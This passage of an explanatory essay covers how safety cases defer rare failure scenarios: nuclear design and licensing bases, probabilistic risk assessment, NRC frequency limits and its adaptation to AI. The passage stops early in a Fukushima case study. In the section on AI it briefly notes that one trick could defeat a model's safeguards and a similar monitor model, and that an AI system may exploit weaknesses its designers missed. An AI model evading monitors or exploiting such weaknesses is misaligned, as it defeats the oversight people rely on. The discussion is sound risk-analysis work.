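# Deferring Low-Probability Failure Scenarios Outside the Design Basis in AI Safety Cases

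## What a design basis is and what it means to defer a scenario

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, an outside reviewer or the company's own board uses it to decide whether the system may operate. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice, in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, argues that it has met the goal. The idea has since reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted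 in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their plans for more capable models.

No safety case covers everything that could go wrong. Safety case writers choose which events to plan for and leave out some they consider too unlikely, often promising to return to them later. Nuclear engineers have the most developed vocabulary for describing which events are planned for and which are left out.

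### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of the claim that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb. The argument is that a nuclear explosion needs more fissile material than the core contains by design. The evidence would be the core's design documents and the records of the fuel that went into it. A sceptic can then challenge the physics or check the records.

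Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a weaker case for the same claim, in which the core does hold a significant amount of fissile material but the operator calculates that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring it into a critical arrangement. Unlike the argument from the design, which rules the scenario out, this argument leaves it possible and assigns it a low probability. An operator may be tempted to defer scenarios of this kind.

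For AI models, AISI expects developers to combine experiments and mathematical arguments with negative evidence, such as a safeguard that a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) failed to break. A failed search for flaws supports a claim only if the searchers were capable and had good reason to try, so the developer also has to argue that both were true.

How well safety cases work is uncertain. Habli and colleagues favour them, but acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they look sensible rather than on conclusive evidence, and that they can turn into paperwork. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also warn that pressure to move fast reduces scrutiny, and that AI tools can produce a coherent-looking document that no human properly understands. They consider both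 dangers acute for frontier AI. Pressure to move fast also gives developers a reason to defer difficult scenarios.

### The design basis and the licensing basis

Suppose a power company builds a nuclear plant on a coast. Its engineers study past waves, decide that the plant must withstand waves up to 6 metres high, and size the sea wall to match. The 6-metre wave is now part of the plant's design basis, the set of events that the operator must show the plant can withstand.

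In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.2 Definitions* describes design bases as the functions that a structure or component must perform, together with the values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". Somebody chooses those values, based either on accepted engineering practice or on analysis of a postulated accident. For plants under a newer set of US rules, section 53.415 of the same code requires that safety-related equipment keep working through floods, tsunamis and other external hazards up to the chosen level. That duty ends at the chosen level, so a 7-metre wave at the imaginary plant would fall outside it.

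The method is attractive because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, the possible events are infinite in number and engineers need some way to bound them. One common way is to pick a justified worst case of each type, such as the largest credible tsunami. A wall that holds back 6 metres of water also holds back 5, so engineers need not analyse each smaller wave separately. However, they must judge which waves are credible from limited knowledge of the sea.

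A 7-metre wave is a beyond-design-basis event, meaning it is rarer or more severe than anything in the design basis. Engineers analyse such events under looser rules or not at all. The plant may still withstand the wave if the wall has a metre to spare, or the water may pour over the top and flood every generator at once. Engineers call this kind of abrupt worsening a cliff edge.

The licensing basis is wider than the design basis and includes everything a regulator relied on in granting permission to operate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Licensing basis* defines it as the documents or technical criteria on which the NRC issues a licence. *§ 54.3 Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the contents in detail. They include the rules that apply to the particular plant, its design basis, and the operator's written commitments that are on the official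 file and still in effect, such as those made in letters answering the regulator.

The difference between the licensing basis and the design basis matters whenever an operator postpones something. If the company on the coast writes to the regulator promising to restudy the tsunami hazard within three years, the promise becomes part of the licensing basis, but the design basis and the wall both stay at 6 metres. If an engineer makes the same promise in a meeting and nobody files it, the promise is part of neither basis.

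### Four outcomes for a known scenario

Now suppose a geologist finds traces of an ancient 9-metre wave near the plant. The operator can design against such a wave by adding it to the design basis and then raising the wall or moving the generators uphill. This is the most demanding option and usually the most expensive.

The operator can instead leave the design basis unchanged and analyse the 9-metre wave under looser rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards that many countries use, calls accidents treated this way design extension conditions. Its 2024 guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, sets out how the requirements differ. A design-basis accident should have minor radiological consequences at most and require no protective measures outside the site. For a design extension condition, measures such as evacuation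 are acceptable if they are limited in duration and area and people have time to carry them out.

The calculations are also looser. An IAEA definition allows "best estimate" methods for design extension conditions, which use realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. The newer US rules, published in March 2026, relax the limits on which equipment the analysis can count on. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.020 Definitions*, the analysis of a design-basis accident relies on safety-related equipment, which gets the strictest treatment. For "very unlikely event sequences", engineers may take into account the expected response of everything in the plant, whatever its safety class.

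A third possibility is to accept the 9-metre wave as residual risk, meaning risk that remains after all safeguards and that someone knowingly accepts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a practice among safety engineers in which a "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it, and the developer documents what it has done so far. British regulation applies the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner may stop once the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. To make that comparison, the owner needs at least a rough idea of how large the risk is.

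Finally, the operator can keep the plant running and promise to look into the 9-metre wave later. This is a deferral, a decision to operate now and assess or fix an identified scenario later. Accepting the risk would leave the plant running behind the same wall, but the operator would then be claiming to have weighed the risk rather than admitting that the work is unfinished.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own method for safety cases does not allow deferral. They record each doubt about the argument as a "defeater", and a case is complete only when every defeater has been refuted or accepted as a residual risk. By that standard, deferring a scenario means letting the system operate with an incomplete safety case.

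### When a deferral is temporary

Deferring can still be reasonable. A survey of the sea bed may take years, and shutting a power plant in the meantime has costs of its own. Much then depends on whether anything will bring the delay to an end. A deferral is temporary if the record contains all of the following:

- **A named owner:** a person or body who must do the postponed work.
- **A date or trigger:** a day, or an observable event, on which the work falls due.
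- **A stated consequence:** what happens to the system's permission to operate if the owner misses the date or ignores the trigger.
- **Interim protection:** extra safeguards or limits on use that apply until the work is complete.

The imaginary operator would meet this test by stating in a filed letter that its chief engineer will deliver a new tsunami study by 30 June 2028, that the reactor will shut down if the study is late, and that spare generators will stand on the hill until then. A promise to "keep the matter under review" would meet no part of the test. Without a date or trigger, a deferral can leave the scenario unassessed or unfixed indefinitely. A date without a consequence is only slightly better, because the operator can keep moving it.

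Each part of the test has roots in existing practice. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard logs, in which an organisation keeps track of the hazards it must reduce, and linked tracking systems that allocate actions for each unacceptable hazard, which is how a scenario acquires an owner. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a trigger in its sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model, intended only as an illustration. The sketch allows a margin for improvement after the model's assessment. This margin covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and the gains from further training with over 10% of the original computing effort. Once the model passes that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. As a deferral, this has a trigger but no consequence, because the sketch leaves open whether the model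 stays in service while the developer writes the new case.

Interim protection draws on an engineering model that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which a system can be working normally, in error, in a safe state with little loss, or in a failure that does harm. Engineers can work on every step between these states. The generators on the hill would not keep a 9-metre wave out, but they could stop a flood from becoming a meltdown. Bloomfield and Rushby also want decision-makers to ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether they could recover from it. Where recovery is impossible, as with the release of secret information, a date for further study offers little reassurance, and safety depends mostly on the interim protection.

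### Resilience inside and outside the design basis

Bloomfield and Rushby define resilience broadly as a system's capacity to return to its original state after a shock, and they divide it into two types. Type 1 is resilience to events within the design basis, which is familiar engineering. Designers add back-up pumps and make sure that the plant can tolerate faults, and they often succeed. Type 2 is resilience to events beyond the design basis, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "more formidable challenge". Improving Type 2 resilience may also reduce Type 1, because a system with more varied parts, more connections and more spare resources may cope better with surprises but cost more and perform less well against the events its designers planned for.

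They suggest splitting this second type again, into known threats that people consider incredible or ignore "for some reason", and "black swans" that nobody has described. Only known threats can be deferred, because a scenario that nobody has thought of cannot have an owner or a due date. The best defence against black swans is a general ability to detect trouble, limit the loss and recover.

Known threats include both a 9-metre wave that geologists have studied and judged not credible and a 9-metre wave in a report that nobody at the company has opened. After a flood, the operator might call either one unforeseeable. The written record of who decided what, and when, distinguishes the two cases.

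### What plays the part of a design basis for AI

Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the 6-metre wave. Developers do list threat models, which describe ways an AI system could cause harm, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Feakins and colleagues see a close match between a threat model and what safety engineers call a hazardous event. Developers use the list to decide which dangers to test for and guard against, much as engineers use a design basis that names floods and earthquakes. What goes on the list depends heavily on how bad an outcome must be to count. Feakins and colleagues discuss Clymer and colleagues' definition of catastrophe, which involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only at that scale of harm, and who decides.

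The closest AI equivalent to the height of the wall is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer says it will apply further assessment or safeguards. Feakins and colleagues compare these thresholds with safety integrity levels, the graded targets for risk reduction that other industries use. However, safety integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, while AI developers set their own thresholds under voluntary commitments. A model's abilities can also grow with further training or better tools, sometimes after its release, whereas upgrading a plant does not make the sea rise. This is why Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a margin for improvement.

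Driverless cars have something closer to a real boundary in the operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather and speeds in which a car is meant to operate. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such domains, like the pressure and temperature limits in a nuclear plant, as regions where the system stays safe and which a fairly simple monitor can enforce. A general-purpose model rarely has such a boundary. Buhl and colleagues expect it to be released widely, to many users who can use it for open-ended purposes.

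Bloomfield and Rushby warn that for AI applications "it may be difficult to enumerate a set with adequate coverage". The nuclear method works because protection against a large flood also covers smaller ones. Attacks on an AI model can't be ranked this way. A model may refuse an elaborate request for dangerous instructions and then comply with a plainer version in another language, so passing the hardest test does not guarantee passing the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby also report the claim that serious failures increasingly arise when ordinary variations in a complex system coincide, which leaves no single event to list. They find no explanation of how the companies behind the Seoul Commitments, a set of AI safety pledges from 2024, selected the worst cases that those pledges address. When a scenario is missing from an AI safety case, a reader often cannot tell whether the developer judged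 it not credible, postponed it or never thought of it.

Calculations, field experience and experiments can help estimate how rare a scenario is, but they cannot show whether anyone revisited it after deferring it. Regulators' follow-up records and reviews of published safety cases can help with that. Accident investigations show the harm that may result when nobody revisits a deferred scenario, but not how many other scenarios went unrevisited without causing harm.

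## How probabilistic risk assessment sets rare scenarios aside, and how its numbers have held up

In the late 1940s, US reactor designers decided which accidents to plan for largely by imagination. Edward Teller, who chaired the committee that reviewed their plans, later recalled that it asked each planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one, and if it found a plausible example, it judged the planner's analysis inadequate. In 1959 Clifford Beck, a government regulator, conceded that nobody could define a "credible accident" objectively and that looking for one involved "some sense of futility and frustration". The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide for companies seeking reactor licences, quotes both men. It also describes the list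 of example accidents that followed in 1966 and the standard review plan for water-cooled reactors that followed in 1975.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) replaces some of this judgement with arithmetic. Analysts list accident sequences and estimate how often each would occur and how bad it would be. They can then compare a rare flood with a common pump failure, and a regulator can state openly how rare a scenario must be before engineers may set it aside.

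### An event tree, worked through

An event tree begins with an initiating event, a disturbance the plant has to respond to. It then branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Suppose a flood reaches a plant's flood barrier once in 1,000 years on average, and the barrier fails in 1 flood out of 100. When the barrier fails, the operators try to restore cooling with portable pumps, and they fail 1 time in 10.

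| What happens | Calculation | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flood comes, barrier holds | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | about 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Barrier fails, operators restore cooling | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | 9 in a million a year |
| Barrier fails, operators fail too | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 in a million a year |

Only the last path damages the reactor core. Adding up the frequencies of all such paths, from every initiating event, gives the core damage frequency, the main result of most nuclear PRAs. Analysts usually also report the frequency of accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on.

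The multiplication is valid only if each probability accounts for everything that has already happened on the path. The barrier's 1 in 100 figure might come from routine inspections that found rusted seals or a gate left open. But suppose any flood high enough to reach the barrier also carries debris that breaks it. The barrier then fails every time, even though its inspection results would be the same. The calculation becomes 1/1,000 × 1 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a hundred times higher than before.

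Even partial dependence raises the estimate. If only one flood in ten carries the debris, the result is about 11 in a million, eleven times the original estimate. If every flood both carries the debris and disables the portable pumps, core damage becomes as frequent as the flood. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami similarly disabled several sources of backup power.

The NRC guide tells applicants to look for links of this kind, such as an earthquake that starts fires inside the plant, a tsunami that follows an earthquake, or an event that affects several reactors on one site. However, if the analysts overlook a link, they would still report 1 in a million, and nothing in the result would reveal the omission.

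The inputs also vary in quality. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. But analysts have to estimate the likelihood of extreme floods and of operators' mistakes under stress by extrapolating from short records or asking experts.

### Screening and the sum of what it removes

A PRA for a real plant can contain thousands of sequences, and modelling each one takes work. Analysts therefore use screening, which means dropping a scenario from detailed analysis if its estimated frequency or consequence is below a set value.

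Solar storms are a typical candidate for exclusion. A storm stronger than the one of March 1989 has an estimated frequency of about 2 in 100 a year, so it is not rare, and it could cut a plant off from the electricity grid. In some new reactor designs, though, the chance that losing the grid leads to core damage may be 1 in a million or less. Multiplying the two gives about 2 in 100 million a year or less, so an analyst can reasonably set the scenario aside.

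Screening can miss a large combined risk because analysts apply the limit to one scenario at a time. Suppose a team drops 200 scenarios that would damage the core, each with a frequency of 5 in 10 million a year. The dropped scenarios alone could total 200 × 5/10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which the NRC has long used as a benchmark for core damage from all causes combined.

This is close to a worst case, since many of the scenarios would probably be far below the limit. But a screening analysis often stops once it has shown that a scenario is below the limit, so nobody knows how far below it is.

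Whether a scenario is set aside also depends on how the team divides up the scenarios. A flood with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year stays in the analysis if it appears as a single entry. If the team splits it into 200 equally likely versions by height, season and wind direction, each has a frequency of 5 in 10 million a year, and the team could drop them all. The NRC guide offers some protection against this. Applicants should group initiating events that call for a similar response, and they should give a technical basis, allowing for uncertainty, for any event they screen out. Once they have worked out the event sequences, they should assign every one to a category and eliminate none.

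Screening also gives no protection against scenarios that were never listed, so the NRC wants applicants to start with "a blank sheet of paper" and compare their results with existing lists only at the end. An engineer who starts from a ready-made list tends to check which entries apply and may not ask what is missing. The guide recommends a team of at least three people and a combination of search methods. Some methods trace the effects of a component's failure, while others work back from an accident to its possible causes. The NRC's independent advisory committee had pressed for a search without preconceptions, warning that designers tend to believe new designs are perfect.

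### Frequency classes in US licensing

PRA results can also determine how strictly engineers must treat the scenarios that remain. The Licensing Modernization Project, an industry effort, published a scheme for this in 2019, and the NRC has endorsed it as a voluntary method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The scheme sorts whole event sequences by their estimated frequency per plant-year (one plant operating for one year).

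| Class | Estimated frequency per plant-year |
| --- | --- |
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more |
| Design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Below the classes | less than 5 in 10 million |

Sequences below the last limit stay in the PRA, where analysts use them to check for cliff edges, but they do not form a licensing class. The scheme also limits the plant's total risk, which partly addresses the problem of many small scenarios adding up, though the totals can only include sequences that somebody has modelled.

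In the flood example, the original estimate of 1 in a million a year makes core damage a beyond-design-basis event. Including the debris raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000 a year, the bottom edge of the design-basis class. The assumption about debris therefore determines whether engineers must design against the sequence under strict rules or may analyse it under looser ones.

The newer US rules of March 2026, known as Part 53, build on the same idea and sort event sequences into anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely ones. Applicants must sort them using a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation, or a mixture of the two. The older Part 50 requires neither from applicants for a construction permit or operating licence, while Part 52 requires a PRA. Part 53 applicants must also analyse at least one design-basis accident under the strict rules, however low their estimated risk.

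PRA does not get the same quality control as the design. According to the NRC, a PRA is not part of a plant's design-basis information, so the agency's main quality-assurance rules do not cover the search for initiating events or the analysis of sequences. They do cover the final selection of events for the licence. The guide also calls for qualified staff and an independent review at the earlier stages, but the final selection could comply with every rule and still contain an error from those stages.

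### The July 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed adding frequency limits to Parts 50 and 52, its main licensing rules for decades. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would define a design-basis event as an initiating event whose frequency is at or above a "determinate, data-backed threshold". A beyond-design-basis event would fall below that threshold but at or above a second one, the threshold for credibility. Beyond-design-basis events would also include any other event that a regulation specifically requires applicants to consider, however rare.

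Events below both thresholds would drop out of the analysis unless a regulation names them. The NRC acknowledges that the new definition could eliminate some events that applicants find non-credible.

The proposed definitions contain no numbers. The NRC leaves both thresholds to be set in a draft guide, DG-1454, and the rule itself requires only that each threshold "provides an appropriate level of safety and is deemed acceptable by the NRC". Because the numbers would be in guidance, applicants could argue for a different approach without requesting a formal exemption, and the NRC could later move the line between credible and non-credible events without changing the rule.

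The Licensing Modernization Project classifies whole sequences, including the failures of safeguards, while DG-1454 would classify only initiating events. The NRC prefers DG-1454's approach because applicants under Part 50 would otherwise need something close to a full risk assessment to calculate the frequency of each sequence.

Looking only at initiating events makes the method harder to manipulate. In the flood example, the initiating event has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, and no claim about the strength of the barrier can make it look rarer. However, the analyst can miss accidents in which an ordinary disturbance combines with several failures. Examples include a transient without scram, in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down after a routine upset, and a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. The NRC already has separate regulations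 for both, and the proposal would leave them in place.

The main argument for frequency limits is that engineers who spend months on an accident that will almost certainly never happen have less time for a valve that sticks every few years. The executive order behind the proposal, signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". At the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, said the limits would screen out extremely unlikely initiating events and make reviews more consistent. He said staff and applicants had often spent a lot of time debating whether a design needed exemptions. Outsiders can also check whether an applicant applied a published limit correctly, which they couldn't do when the choice depended on which accidents a committee could imagine.

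The NRC's history supports a middle category. The agency at first considered treating events such as station blackout as design-basis events, but decided that plants could handle them adequately under less strict rules. However, station blackout and transients without scram both lay outside the original design basis, and the NRC added requirements for them only after risk studies and operating experience had shown that they mattered. Any fixed limit therefore needs a way to bring excluded events back into consideration. Under the proposal, the NRC could do this by naming an event in a regulation, though that process is slow.

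The new definitions would apply to applications submitted at least 180 days after the final rule takes effect, and existing licence holders could choose to adopt them. Setting aside an event that falls below the credibility threshold is not a deferral as long as everyone accepts the probability estimate, because nobody has promised to return to it. But this also means that nobody is assigned to revisit the event by a set date. If new evidence later makes it look ten times more likely, a reassessment depends on someone noticing.

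### Doubt about the argument itself

A very small frequency is believable only if the argument behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) wrote about this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, partly in response to claims that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. They asked how much such a claim should reassure people who accept that the scientists may have made a mistake.

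Suppose an analyst calculates the yearly probability of an accident. The argument behind the calculation is either sound or flawed, so the full probability has two parts:

P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

The analyst's report gives only the first factor, P(accident if sound). Since the first part of the sum cannot be negative, the full probability can't be lower than the second part:

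P(accident) ≥ P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analyst calculates the probability of a failure as 1 in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind this figure is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the true probability is 1 in 100. The possible flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million, which brings the total to about 11 in a million, eleven times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation until it gives 1 in a billion only lowers the total to about 10 in a million. Adding safeguards within the same argument barely helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

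The flood example fits this pattern. Suppose the analysts are 95% sure that the flood does not affect the barrier, but if they are wrong, the flood always breaks it. The combined estimate is 0.95 × 1 in a million plus 0.05 × 1 in 10,000, or about 6 in a million. A 5% doubt about one assumption makes the estimated risk about six times as large.

Ord and his co-authors distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. Checking the arithmetic catches only calculation errors. One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal, and the yield was 15 megatons, well over twice what they had expected.

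Both of the formula's new inputs are guesses, because nobody has a good way to measure the chance that a particular PRA is badly flawed, or how likely an accident would be if it were. A flaw can also make a PRA too pessimistic. So the formula cannot show that any given plant is dangerous, but it does show how much confidence a low number requires. Someone who relies on a limit of 5 in 10 million, and thinks a flawed argument would mean a true frequency of 1 in 100, would need to put the chance of a flaw below 1 in 20,000, which few analysts could honestly do for a first-of-a-kind design.

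A second argument based on different data and assumptions can help, because both would have to fail together. Two PRAs that use the same flood record give less protection than they seem to, because an error in that record could affect both.

### Calculated and observed core damage

The nuclear industry has operated for long enough to allow a rough test of PRA. The first major PRA of commercial reactors, the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Later PRAs of US plants have mostly given figures between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Figures for newer designs are much lower. The estimate for the Westinghouse AP1000 is about 4 in 10 million a year for accidents that begin inside the plant.

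Power reactors around the world have now accumulated just over 20,000 reactor-years. The observed rate of core melts depends on how one counts them:

| Way of counting | Number | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents: Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima (2011) | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years |
| Reactors: as above, with three at Fukushima | 5 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Reactors, adding partial melts at early and prototype plants | about 12 | about 1 in 1,700 |

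PRAs usually give a frequency per reactor, which supports counting the three Fukushima reactors separately. But one tsunami caused all three melts, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. The broadest count includes events such as the 1966 partial melt at Fermi 1 in Michigan. These were also real core failures, although the reactors had little in common with modern ones.

Even the most favourable count gives a rate three times the 1975 estimate. With only three accidents, though, chance could explain some of the gap. Assuming accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, we can calculate how likely this record would be if the 1975 estimate were correct.

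| Assumed core damage frequency | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record fits an average of 1 in 10,000 well. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with 1 in 20,000, and very hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000 as an average for all the reactors that have ever run. The record is too short to test the AP1000 figure, which would take millions of reactor-years.

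Defenders of PRA reply that this average mixes plants that differ greatly. Chernobyl's reactor had a design that Western regulators would not have licensed, and no Western PRA had covered it. Excluding it leaves two accidents. If the number of reactor-years is kept the same for simplicity, the chance of at least two accidents at a rate of 1 in 100,000 is 1.8%, which is less damning than 0.1% but still low. Excluding accidents after the fact is also risky, because almost every accident reveals something unusual about its plant. An analyst who excluded accidents for that reason would have almost none left to compare with the predictions.

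Defenders also point out that plants improve after accidents, so old accidents may make today's risk look higher than it is. According to the NRC guide, the agency reissued its standard review plan in 1981 with many new positions, most of them related to Three Mile Island. Since Fukushima, reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which is consistent with lower risk but only weak evidence for it. If accidents had continued at their rate up to 2011, about one in 4,700 reactor-years, there would still have been a 28% chance of seeing none in that time.

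Researchers disagree about how strong these replies are. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Suvrat Raju (2016) used Bayesian statistics to compare PRA results with the accident record. He concluded with very high confidence that the record rules out the industry's figures, even if safety standards varied between regions and over time by any reasonable amount. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014) objected to models that treat accidents as independent events with a fixed rate. They gave more weight to recent years and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year about tenfold. One accident can change the estimate this much because so few have occurred.

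Part of the gap may come from what PRAs leave out. Many published core damage frequencies cover only events that start inside the plant, so they exclude earthquakes and external floods. Comparing such a figure with all observed core melts does not fairly test the calculation, but it is a valid objection to presenting the figure as the plant's total risk.

On this evidence, PRA is more useful for finding and comparing weak points than for establishing that a plant's total risk is extremely low. Engineers can learn from an event tree that a flood barrier matters more than a second pump, even if both frequencies are off by a factor of five. A decision to drop a scenario is more sensitive to such errors because it depends on the scenario's absolute frequency.

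### The risk that builds up during a deferral

A small yearly risk grows when many plants run it for many years. Suppose regulators have identified a hazard that could cause core damage at each of 100 plants with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, and that they allow the plants to operate for ten years while the owners study it. The chance that a given plant gets through one year is 0.9999. There are 100 × 10 = 1,000 plant-years, so the chance of at least one accident is:

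1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The owner of a single plant faces a risk of about 0.1% over the ten years, which may look too small to justify an expensive shutdown. But a regulator responsible for all 100 plants faces nearly a 10% chance of an accident from a hazard it knew about and agreed to postpone addressing.

Cutting the delay to five years lowers the chance of an accident to 4.9%. Interim protection that makes the accident ten times less likely lowers it to about 1%, even if the study takes the full ten years. If ten such hazards were all postponed for a decade, the chance of at least one accident would be about 63%, a combined risk that a regulator who approves each delay separately may never calculate.

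The calculation assumes that accidents at different plants are independent. A single earthquake could strike several plants together, which would make accidents less frequent but larger.

It also assumes that the frequency is known, but studies are usually done because it isn't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true frequency is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, and that it is the same for every plant. The chance of an accident somewhere in the fleet within ten years is then about 7%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of the higher frequency, which would make the chance of an accident 63%. An early, rough study that can tell the two frequencies apart could therefore be more useful than a precise one that arrives in year ten.

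In the US, such work can take years. When an operator finds a significant error in its computer model of emergency cooling, it must report the error and propose a schedule for a new analysis. If the error pushes the results past the safety limits, the operator must also take immediate steps to comply. The NRC has accepted schedules of up to four years, and it manages them through commitments that can change with operating conditions. If a schedule slips from four years to eight, the plant runs about twice the total risk.

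### Adapting the method to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for general-purpose AI models. They argue that developers currently test selected dangers and often don't record why they chose them or what they assumed. Their method comes with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

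The assessors start by looking for hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues have them go through the "aspects" of an AI system. These include its capabilities, the subjects it knows about, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code or sending messages. Aspects take the place of the pumps, valves and cables that a nuclear analyst would go through, because a neural network does not divide neatly into parts with separate functions. The aim is to cover the whole range of possible dangers, including those that nobody has publicised.

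For each hazard, the assessors trace a pathway from the aspect to harm in society. They work in both directions, asking what a capability could lead to and what would have to happen for a given harm to occur. The pathway continues past the model's output to the people and institutions it affects, where the harm may spread or grow.

The assessors then break each pathway into smaller pieces and estimate its likelihood and severity. For each estimate, they choose a broad band, typically an order of magnitude wide, using reference examples to stay consistent. Wisakanto and colleagues do not ask for exact probabilities, because new or very rare events have few or no past cases to count. The assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

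Next, they compare these estimates with test results. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system might gain unauthorised access to sensitive information. Theoretical analysis suggests possible routes of attack, and testing shows which of them work. The results help correct the estimates, and the analysis suggests what to test next. The workbook then combines the estimates into a report card, which decision-makers can consider alongside other evidence and their own criteria for acceptable risk.

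Assessors rely on judgement at nearly every stage. They have to decide which hazards need a pathway, where a pathway ends, which band fits, and how much weight to give a successful attack in a laboratory. Test results can narrow some of these choices, but they provide little evidence about how many people will try to misuse a model, or how well a hospital or a power grid would cope with the consequences.

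Uncertainty also grows as the estimates along a pathway are multiplied. In an invented example, criminals make between 10 and 100 serious attempts a year to misuse a model. The safeguards fail in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 attempts, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of those failures lead to a disaster. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 disaster in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 100 years. Each of the three estimates is uncertain by a factor of 10, but the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. The Licensing Modernization Project's beyond-design-basis class spans a factor of only 200. With a range this wide, an assessor could not tell whether the scenario belongs inside the design basis or beyond it.

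Dependence is also harder to handle. Every copy of a model shares the same weights, so a trick that defeats the safeguards once may work everywhere until the developer fixes it. If a developer uses a similar model to monitor the first one, the same trick may defeat both, much as the debris in the flood example defeats the barrier. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may itself find and exploit weaknesses that its designers did not know about, which a flood cannot do. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Developers also update their models often, so an estimate may describe a system that is no longer in use.

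The exercise is still useful. A written estimate with reasons gives critics something specific to challenge, and a developer who has to fill in a band for every hazard cannot skip one unnoticed. The estimates may also be good enough to show which of two dangers deserves attention first. But they are a poor basis for dropping a scenario as too unlikely, because AI has no equivalent of 20,000 reactor-years to check them against. For dangers that nobody has foreseen, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk, though the size of that buffer is also a matter of judgement.

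## Accident investigations in which a rare scenario had been postponed

After a serious accident, investigators and courts can obtain minutes, emails and draft calculations that companies normally keep private. From these they can often establish who knew about a scenario, how likely it seemed at the time, and why someone put off dealing with it. The records are unusually full for the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006, and the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

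### The 15.7-metre estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the plant in the 1960s, it planned for a wave of 3.1 metres, based on the 1960 tsunami from Chile. In 2002 it recalculated with a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and got 5.4 to 5.7 metres. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, the company responded with measures such as raising pumps and making buildings more watertight. The emergency seawater pumps stood on ground 4 metres above the local reference level, and the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres.

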